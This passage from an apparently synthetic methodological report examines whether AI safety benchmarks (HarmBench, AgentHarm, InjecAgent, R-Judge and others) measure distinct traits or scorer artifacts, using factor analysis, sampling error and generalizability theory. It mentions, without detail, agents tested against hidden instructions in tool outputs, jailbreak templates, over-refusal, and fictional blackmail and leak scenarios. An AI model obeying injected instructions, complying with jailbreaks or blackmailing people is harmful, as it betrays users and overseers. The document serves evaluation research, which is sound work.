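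Different factors can still be related, and there is some agreement across scorers. The average correlation among five harm benchmarks is 0.57. If these are the five refusal tests in the table, the average covers ten pairs. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89, and AHB probably correlates with each of them at 0.7 or more. The other seven pairs, which have dissimilar scorers, would then average between 0.4 and 0.5, clearly above zero but slightly below the 0.52 and 0.58 for pairs with similar scorers and different traits. By Campbell and Fiske's standards, the pairs that share a trait should have the higher correlations.

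The interpretation of the contextual-harm factor depends largely on whether a refusal phrase counts as a pass or a failure on Health-ORSC, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't state. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure over-refusal and "safe completion", or giving safe, general help with borderline health questions. If a refusal phrase counts as a pass on both Health-ORSC and AdvBench, a model that often uses such phrases will do well on both, and "contextual harm" may be little more than a measure of how often models use them. If it counts as a failure on Health-ORSC, frequent use of these phrases would push the correlation below zero, so the observed 0.58 would be evidence against the scorer explanation.

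The scorer explanation is more doubtful for truthfulness, because the two truthfulness scorers are only loosely alike. When the team collected answers from the same models again, a model's result changed on a median of 2.8 percent of Do-Not-Answer items but 25 percent of TruthfulQA items. TruthfulQA's similarity score seems very sensitive to small changes in wording.

Refusal strictness is the factor most likely to measure what its name describes. LLM judges score both HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard, yet models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern across refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. Differences in how readily models refuse would produce this pattern. A judge that misclassified one model's answers as refusals could also produce it, but several judges would have to make the same error to produce correlations of about −0.7.

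A more direct test would be to rescore the saved AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer answers with HarmBench's judge and repeat the factor analysis. Other researchers could do this because the team has released its data. It would take about 177,000 judgments for 134 models. If both benchmarks moved to the refusal-strictness factor, that would mean their original scorers had kept them off it. If they stayed where they were, the requests themselves must differ in some way that affects models' answers.

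### Why factor analysis cannot supply the names

A factor is a column of loadings, and researchers name it based on the tests that load on it. When those tests share both a harm and a scorer, researchers can't tell from the loadings which of the two produced the correlation. In the additive model described at the start, such tests correlate at λ² + μ², and the two terms can't be recovered from their sum alone. Models with explicit method factors can separate them, but only if some tests share only a harm and others share only a scorer.

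The factors are also partly the analyst's choice. Suppose F and G are two unrelated factors. Test X loads on F at 0.8 and not at all on G, while test Y loads on both at 0.6. The predicted correlation between the tests is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.48. The analyst could instead use two new factors, one proportional to the sum of F and G and the other to their difference. Test X then loads on both new factors at 0.57, while test Y loads on the sum at 0.85 and not at all on the difference. The predicted correlation is still 0.48, but the test that loads on a single factor is now Y instead of X.

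Researchers choose among equivalent factor solutions using a rule called a rotation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one that allows factors to correlate. Such rules usually favour solutions in which each test loads mainly on one factor, because these are easier to interpret. But tests can load on the same factor because they measure the same harm or because they share a scorer, and the rule doesn't distinguish between the two.

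Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their factor labels "summaries of loading patterns, not necessarily validated constructs". They say that important safety claims based on the factors would need evidence that the factors agree with other measures and predict behaviour. In a post accompanying *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, they say they interpreted the factors from the content of the benchmarks. The paper lists the scorers but doesn't compare them with the factors.

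*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises a separate concern, that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that the standard methods were developed for. Human tests tend to have thousands of test-takers, while these factors come from 134 models, many of them closely related.

### Splits between questions with the same scorer

If the factors reflected only response format and scorer, questions that share both should all fall on one factor. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, offers a way to check this. Ai2 analysed the answers of 100 open-weight models to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, using a version of item response theory that gives each model several traits and lets each question depend on more than one. The analysis used no information about what the benchmarks were meant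 to measure. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety. The same dimensions reappeared whenever Ai2 repeated the analysis, but the scorers stayed the same each time, so this stability can't rule out method variance.

Ten of the benchmarks come from the safety suite used for Ai2's Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* describes how the suite scores them. The direction of a dimension is arbitrary, so the safety correlations below have their signs reversed so that higher means safer.

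| Benchmark | Response format and scorer | Correlation with general reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakTrigger | Free text, WildGuard | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| WildJailbreak | Free text, WildGuard | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| HarmBench | Free text, WildGuard | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Do-Anything-Now | Free text, WildGuard | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| WildGuardTest | Free text, WildGuard | 0.40 | 0.87 |
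| StrongREJECT | Free text, its own classifier | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | Free text, WildGuard | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | Free text, its own classifier | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | Multiple choice, exact match | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Multiple choice, exact match | −0.89 | −0.21 |

The WildGuard classifier, built on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, detects harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals separately (*WildGuard*, 2024). The safety dimension isn't specific to this classifier, since StrongREJECT aligns with that dimension almost as strongly when scored by a different classifier.

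Harm and method are still badly confounded in the table. Every benchmark that aligns strongly with safety uses free text and a classifier. Both multiple-choice tests align with general reasoning, as do the six reasoning benchmarks, most of which are scored by comparing an extracted answer with a key. The dimensions could therefore be named "classifier" and "answer key". Ai2's names also make sense, because BBQ requires careful reading and WMDP tests technical knowledge. WMDP's correlation is negative because the suite counts wrong answers as safe.

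WildJailbreak allows a cleaner comparison because all its prompts take free-text answers and are scored with WildGuard's refusal label. It has 2,000 harmful prompts, where a refusal is a pass, and 250 harmless ones that look like attacks, where a refusal is a failure. Ai2 found that the harmless prompts align more closely with general reasoning than with the safety dimension. This is evidence against a pure method explanation, because if the safety dimension measured only how readily WildGuard labels a model's answers as refusals, the harmless prompts should align negatively with it.

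The evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because models seldom refuse the harmless prompts. *Olmo 3* reports results for 36 models and training stages, and 28 of them answered more than 96 percent of these prompts, while refusal rates on the harmful prompts ranged from 0.3 to 99.6 percent. Scores on the harmless prompts vary so little that a few weak models that misunderstood the prompts could explain the link between these scores and reasoning.

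XSTest would be a better test. It also mixes harmless and harmful prompts and uses the same refusal label, but its overall scores in *Olmo 3* range from 59.5 to 95.1 percent. It correlates about equally with safety and reasoning, as it would if the harmful half correlated with safety and the harmless half with reasoning. Ai2 reports correlations only for the combined score, so we don't know whether the harmless half accounts for the link with reasoning.

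HarmBench also splits by type of request. Direct requests and contextual requests, which come with a supporting document or other background, align with safety. Copyright requests, such as those for song lyrics, lean towards general reasoning. WildGuard judges all three types in Ai2's suite.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found a similar division with different scorers. They used HELM's HarmBench results for 81 models, where GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B had judged every answer. An answer passed only if both judges gave it a perfect score. They then tested how well different sets of traits predicted held-out results.

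| Traits given to each model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| One trait (best version) | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten traits, without labels | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three traits: direct, contextual and copyright requests | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, one for each category of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

Log-loss penalises a prediction for giving the actual result a low probability, so lower is better. Predicting the results from one trait gave a higher log-loss than predicting them from several, even though the format and judges never changed. Differences between scorers therefore can't be the only source of dimensions in safety benchmarks.

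But the dimensions aren't clearly harms either. Sorting HarmBench items by request type predicted results almost as well as sorting them by harm, and it used fewer traits. Both groupings put the 100 copyright items on a separate trait, which may account for much of the groupings' success. The copyright trait correlated at 0.45 with the direct trait and 0.60 with the contextual trait, while those two correlated at 0.79 with each other.

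Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright items to see whether the direct and contextual requests still needed separate traits. Two traits did better than one in all five tests, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293). The one-trait formula was the two-parameter version, which had done much worse on the full data than the simpler version with equal discriminations (0.470 against 0.330). It had also fitted the training answers worse, which shouldn't happen with a more flexible formula, so the estimation had probably gone wrong. If the same problem affected the comparison without the copyright items, the advantage of a second trait may be exaggerated.

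The separation of copyright is more convincing because it appears under both WildGuard and the two LLM judges. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether a model memorised it in training, which would also explain the link with general reasoning if more capable models memorise more. The scorers may still contribute to the separation, since copyright was the category in which Zhang's judge was most sensitive to the wording of its prompt, and general-purpose harm judges may all handle copyright poorly. HarmBench's own copyright check could test this, but neither study used it.

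## Four agent-safety benchmarks, and how many models an estimate needs

Rescoring saved answers could show whether a factor follows the harm or the scorer, but only if the correlations behind the factor are accurate. Researchers estimate each correlation from a limited number of models, and a small set can produce a strong correlation by chance. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which tested agents, models that use tools such as email for multi-step tasks. They ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 to see whether a developer choosing a model could use one benchmark's score in place of another's.

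| Benchmark | What the model does | What determines the score | Models with usable scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Reads 571 records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe | The model's own verdict, compared with the benchmark's label | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Acts as an agent and meets instructions hidden in a tool's output | A rule | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Acts as an agent asked to do something harmful | An LLM grader | 19 |
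| AgentDojo | Acts as an agent and meets hidden instructions | The final state of a simulated environment | 5 |

The benchmarks ranked the models very differently. Of the 18 models with scores on the first three, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score and the worst R-Judge specificity (the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe). R-Judge specificity correlated at 0.30 with InjecAgent and 0.02 with AgentHarm, and InjecAgent correlated at −0.33 with AgentHarm.

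These low correlations can't show whether harm or method matters more, because the three benchmarks differ in both. Only InjecAgent and AgentDojo measure the same trait, resistance to hidden instructions, with different scorers. Their correlation would have been the most informative, but only five models completed AgentDojo.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the scorers handle failure. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can score well. On InjecAgent, Llama 3.1 8B gave a valid output on only 116 of 300 items. Its rate of resisting attacks is 32 percent if invalid outputs are excluded, 12 percent if they count as successful attacks, and 74 percent if they count as safe. Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 70 to 71 percent under all three rules, so the choice of rule determines which of the two models looks safer.

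The best evidence of agreement between methods came from a separate test that gave the models 50 StrongREJECT requests in three jailbreak templates. Wang and colleagues adjusted the scores for performance on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AgentHarm then correlated with the jailbreak test at 0.72 across 19 models, compared with 0.21 for InjecAgent and −0.11 for R-Judge specificity. This is the pattern Campbell and Fiske looked for, because AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests.

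AgentHarm and the jailbreak test also share a method, since both use OpenAI graders. But replacing the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini only lowered the correlation to 0.67, so the shared graders probably explain little of the correlation. Missing results are a bigger concern, because two models had no usable AgentHarm score, and if both had scored 0.90, the correlation would have been 0.46.

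### Always answering "unsafe"

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of records the model labels unsafe that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A program that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1. Its precision is π, the share of all records that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the program's F1 is 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored below 0.690.

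F1 can also give nearly the same score to very different models. The published figures imply that o3-mini flagged about 55 percent of the unsafe records and only 3 percent of the safe ones, for an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B flagged almost all the unsafe records and 96 percent of the safe ones, yet its F1 also works out at about 0.70. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, separates them clearly, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama, compared with 0.5 for the program that always answers "unsafe".

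Wang and colleagues state that all five models below 0.690 can tell safe records from unsafe ones. This is doubtful for Claude 3 Haiku, whose balanced accuracy was 0.51.

F1 therefore partly measures how readily a model answers "unsafe", much as a personality questionnaire can partly measure how readily a model agrees. The scoring formula also affects how closely R-Judge seems to track general knowledge. Across 20 models, MMLU correlated at 0.76 with F1, 0.71 with balanced accuracy and 0.16 with specificity, all computed from the same R-Judge answers.

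### Seven models or eighteen

When Wang and colleagues had results for only seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm correlated at −0.64. This suggested that models that were better at recognising safe behaviour were worse at refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

Sampling error is the difference between a result in a sample and the result in the whole population the sample represents. For a correlation r across n independent models, statisticians usually estimate it with Fisher's transformation:

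z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

For a correlation of 0.4, z is 0.424. With seven models, the standard error is 0.5, so the 95 percent interval for z is 0.424 ± 0.98, or −0.556 to 1.404. Converted back to correlations, the interval is −0.51 to 0.89.

| Number of models | Approximate 95% interval for a correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.51 to 0.89 |
| 18 | −0.08 to 0.73 |
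| 25 | 0.01 to 0.69 |
| 53 | 0.15 to 0.60 |
| 134 | 0.25 to 0.53 |

Desai and colleagues had 53 models, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 134 for their factor analysis. Estimating a correlation of 0.4 to within about 0.1 would take roughly 270 models.

The interval for the correlation of −0.64 runs from about −0.94 to 0.22, so the seven models were not good evidence of a trade-off. Two unrelated rankings of seven models have a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction about a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues found the same proportion when they drew random sets of seven from their 18 models.

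Adding more test questions wouldn't have solved this problem, because the scores of these models were already precise. When each of the three benchmarks was split in half, the two halves ranked the models almost identically, with corrected correlations of at least 0.96. There were too few models to show how the benchmarks relate in general.

Comparing two correlations can take even more models than estimating one. Campbell and Fiske's third criterion compares a same-trait, different-method correlation with a different-trait, same-method correlation. In the second invented case at the start of this report, where the trait dominates, the two correlations are 0.64 and 0.22, and a study would need about 60 independent models for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. In the first case they are 0.36 and 0.43, and the study would need more than 2,000 because the difference is so much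 smaller.

### Models from the same family

Fisher's formula assumes that models' scores are independent, but models from the same family tend to score alike, so a second model from a family adds less information than the first. If all models from the same developer had identical scores, a study of 18 models from eight developers would contain only eight distinct results.

Wang and colleagues compared 18 models from eight developers, including six models from OpenAI. Recalculating from the published scores shows that removing one developer's models can change the correlation between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm considerably. It rises from 0.02 to 0.39 without Meta's three Llama models, and falls to −0.22 if OpenAI's models are removed instead.

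A standard approximation for the effective number of models, when families are of similar size and the true correlation is near zero, is:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × c₁ × c₂)

Here m is the number of models per family, and c₁ and c₂ measure how alike models in one family are on each test, from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues provide rough values of c₁ and c₂ for two tests they ran on a larger set of 33 models from seven developers, which makes m about 4.7. After adjustment for general knowledge, differences between developers accounted for about 34 percent of the variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 57 percent in resisting jailbreaks. With these values, the formula gives an effective number of about 19.

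Resampling whole families, as Desai and colleagues did, accounts for this dependence without requiring these estimates. The resulting intervals are usually wider, and they become unreliable when there are only a few families. Wang and colleagues resampled eight developers and obtained an interval of 0.17 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and the jailbreak test.

Even a wide confidence interval doesn't account for an unrepresentative selection of models, and early samples often consist of whichever models are easiest to run. Across the first nine models, R-Judge specificity correlated with MMLU at 0.85, and Fisher's formula gives an interval of about 0.43 to 0.97. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.16.

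### A matrix of 25 models

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) asked 25 models to rate statements about their own behaviour. Factor analysis of the answers produced five traits, including guardedness (caution and refusal) and verbosity. The models also completed a standard questionnaire on the "Big Five" human personality traits, and Contreras correlated the two sets of scores in what the paper calls a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

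None of the 25 correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The largest was 0.53, and the threshold for significance was about 0.59. A true correlation of 0.4 would reach that threshold in only about one sample in eight, so the lack of significant results is not evidence that the traits are unrelated. Contreras concludes that a matrix of this size has almost no power to test individual correlations.

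Both questionnaires in this matrix use self-ratings on the same five-point scale, so even with more models it would not be a good test of method variance. Other parts of the study compare different methods. When the models chose what they would do in described scenarios instead of rating statements, their rankings in the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07 for matching traits.

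Contreras also had 151 people and three LLM judges rate the models' answers to ordinary requests. The results for guardedness are the most relevant to safety.

| Methods compared | Guardedness | Average over five traits |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings and human ratings | −0.14 | 0.09 |
| Self-ratings and LLM judges | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Human ratings and LLM judges | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Human raters and automated judges broadly agreed on which models were cautious, but the models' self-ratings matched neither. The 95 percent interval for the average correlation between self-ratings and human ratings is −0.07 to 0.18, much narrower than the interval for any single trait. Averaging over traits can therefore help a small sample answer a general question, such as whether self-ratings predict behaviour, even when the sample can't answer it for a particular trait.

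Noise in the human ratings also lowered these correlations. The ratings' reliability was between 0.31 and 0.62, so even a perfect self-report could correlate with them at no more than 0.55 to 0.78. For guardedness, which people rated most reliably, correcting for noise only changes the correlation from −0.14 to −0.18.

### Factor models with traits and methods

Campbell and Fiske compared correlations by eye. Psychologists later turned the comparison into a factor model in which every test depends on one trait factor and one method factor:

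score for trait i under method j = λᵢⱼ × traitᵢ + μᵢⱼ × methodⱼ + error

Unlike the simple additive model at the start, this one gives each test its own loadings and lets traits correlate with other traits and methods with other methods. Traits still do not correlate with methods.

Three traits and three methods give nine tests, with 9 variances and 36 covariances, or 45 numbers in all. The model has 33 parameters: 9 trait loadings, 9 method loadings, 9 error variances, 3 correlations between traits and 3 between methods. The remaining 12 degrees of freedom allow researchers to test whether the model fits. Two traits and two methods would give only 10 numbers for 14 parameters, so the model would have no unique solution.

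Even with enough tests, the model often fails to converge or gives impossible results, such as a negative variance. The main reason is easiest to see when all trait loadings are equal and all method loadings are equal. If traits correlate at ρ and methods at κ, the matrix contains only three different correlations between tests:

- Same trait, different method: λ² + κμ²
- Different trait, same method: ρλ² + μ²
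- Different trait, different method: ρλ² + κμ²

Three equations can't determine the four unknowns λ², μ², ρ and κ. In the first invented case, a trait and a method that each accounted for 36 percent of the variance produced correlations of 0.36, 0.43 and 0.07. The same correlations would arise if traits were unrelated, methods correlated at 0.17, and the trait accounted for 29 percent of the variance and the method for 43 percent, so no number of models could show which description was right.

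Real loadings are never exactly equal, so the factor model usually has a unique solution in principle. But when the loadings are similar, many solutions fit almost equally well, and estimation may not converge on one. Estimating 33 parameters from 18 or 25 related AI models makes this problem much worse.

In 1989 the psychologist Herbert Marsh reviewed these problems and favoured a version that has no method factors and instead lets the errors of tests that share a method correlate freely. With three traits and three methods, this version has 30 parameters and usually converges. But like the simple additive model, it assumes that different methods are unrelated, so if a safety classifier and an LLM judge made the same mistakes, it would attribute those mistakes to the trait.

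The psychologist Michael Eid proposed another solution in 2000, in which researchers choose one method as a reference and give method factors only to the others. This leaves 28 parameters. If human raters are the reference, the trait factor for harmful compliance would represent harmful compliance as people judge it, and the method factor for an LLM judge would represent how its scores consistently differ from what the human ratings predict. This approach suits safety evaluation if people trust one method more than the rest, but choosing a different reference changes what the trait factor means.

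### Generalizability theory

Unlike factor models, generalizability theory divides the variation in scores among the conditions of measurement, then estimates how well a score would hold up under other conditions of the same kind. Gringras applied it to models tested on four benchmarks, each under four conditions: direct questions and three scaffolds (programs that manage calls to a model).

In the analysis, shifts in the overall level of scores between benchmarks count as a main effect of the benchmark, and changes in how the models rank count as part of the interaction between model and benchmark. In Gringras's data, benchmarks accounted for 15.1 percent of the variation in single answers, the interaction for 1.9 percent, and differences between models for 1.5 percent.

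The generalizability coefficient is the share of variation in the models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them:

G = V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model × scaffold) ÷ s + V(model × benchmark) ÷ b + V(rest) ÷ (s × b)]

V is variance, s is the number of arrangements, and b is the number of benchmarks. Using more benchmarks makes the average more reliable because a model's unusually high scores on some benchmarks tend to offset its unusually low scores on others.

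In an earlier version of the study, Gringras reported a coefficient of 0.000, with an interval from 0 to 0.752, and concluded that there was no consistent "overall safety". That conclusion was too strong. Researchers estimate V(model) by subtracting the variation that interactions would produce from the observed variation between averages. Here the result was negative (−0.00034), and Gringras replaced it with zero. This zero means only that the study couldn't detect lasting differences, and the interval allowed for a coefficient as high as 0.75.

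In another error, the 2,000 sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro had come from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The earlier version had used Gemini, second on BBQ but last on sycophancy, as an example of rankings reversing between benchmarks. After Gringras removed those answers and analysed the five models with complete data, the coefficient rose to the 0.25 reported above. Including all six models with a method that allows for missing results gives 0.37, and dropping the sycophancy benchmark gives 0.58.

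The coefficient is therefore too unstable to show whether a general safety score is useful. One mislabelled set of answers changed it from 0 to 0.25, as might be expected with five or six models. Gringras calculates that, if 0.25 were correct, using eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise it to 0.51. The published variances imply that reaching 0.8, a common standard for reliable tests, would take 40 to 50 benchmarks.

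A more precise coefficient still wouldn't separate the effect of harm from the effect of method. Each benchmark in the study measures a different trait, and the over-refusal benchmark uses an LLM judge while the others use multiple choice. Generalizability theory can separate the effects of trait, format and scorer only if researchers vary them independently.

### A proposed framework for language models

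*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general multitrait-multimethod framework for language models. The framework represents each answer as a point in space, with similar meanings close together, so an evaluator can measure how far a model's answers move when the wording, language or assigned persona changes.

The framework compares such movements with ordinary variation by dividing the distance between languages by the variation within English. If a model's answers in English and French are 1.5 units apart, and its answers to different English wordings also vary by 1.5 units, the ratio is 1 and changing the language had no more effect than rewording. A safety evaluator could similarly check whether switching from multiple choice to free text changes a score more than rewording the question does.

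However, the framework isn't a multitrait-multimethod matrix in Campbell and Fiske's sense, because its cells contain different measures, such as "steerability" or "multilingual pluralism gap", instead of correlations across models. Campbell and Fiske's four criteria therefore can't be applied to it. The paper also presents no measurements of any model, so it has no data to support its description of the three traits as unrelated.

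The framework also treats instability as a trait, although it defines instability as a change in scores caused by a change of method. Method variance is therefore both an error to remove from the scores and one of the traits they measure. An evaluator may have good reason to measure instability, but would need at least two independent measures of it to show that it is a consistent property of a model.

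Two further features limit the framework's use for safety. Sakhawat and colleagues exclude computer code, where a one-character change can alter what a program does, so the framework couldn't assess an answer to the keylogger request. It also measures alignment by the distance between a model's average answer and a target, so a model that sometimes refuses harmless questions and sometimes helps with crimes could have an average close to the target.

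### A fully crossed safety study

A study could separate variance due to harm from variance due to method by measuring several traits with the same set of methods. The following design measures three safety traits and uses general knowledge as a control.

| Trait | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with harmful requests | Choose a reply from a list that includes a refusal | Reply to the same request |
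| Social bias | Choose a person or "unknown" | Answer the same question |
| Sycophancy | Choose a reply to a user who has stated an opinion | Reply to the same user |
| General knowledge | Choose a fact | State the fact |

Human raters and an LLM judge would both score each format under the same definitions. For multiple choice, they would label the text of each option once and reuse that label for every model that chooses it. Two formats and two scorers give four methods, which would let researchers separate the effect of the format from that of the scorer.

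The general-knowledge questions would show whether a model is simply good at multiple choice, as the science questions did in *Fake Alignment*. Each harmful request should also have a harmless counterpart so that a model can't get a good score by refusing everything. Invalid outputs need their own category because how they are counted can greatly affect the results, as it did for InjecAgent.

Researchers should correlate human scores from one half of the questions with the judge's scores from the other half. If both scored the same answers, a model's chance lapse on one question would affect both scores and make the methods seem to agree more than they do. Each judge call should score only one trait, to limit the halo effect, in which a judge's impression of one trait influences its scores on others.

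With 60 models and 200 questions per trait in each format, the study would collect 96,000 answers, compared with the 60,112 that Gringras analysed. Human labels for 100 free-text answers per model on each safety trait would add 18,000 ratings. Contreras paid raters $2.50 per session for six answers plus practice and check items. At that rate, the ratings would cost about $7,500 before fees, or twice that with two raters per answer. People reading harmful material should probably be paid more.

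Finding enough independent models would be harder than paying for the study. Desai and colleagues' 53 models came from only 31 families. A study with one model from each of 30 families would have about an even chance of detecting the difference between 0.64 and 0.22 in the second invented case. Averaging over all pairs of traits and methods would improve the odds, but the study still could not detect a difference as small as the one in the first case.
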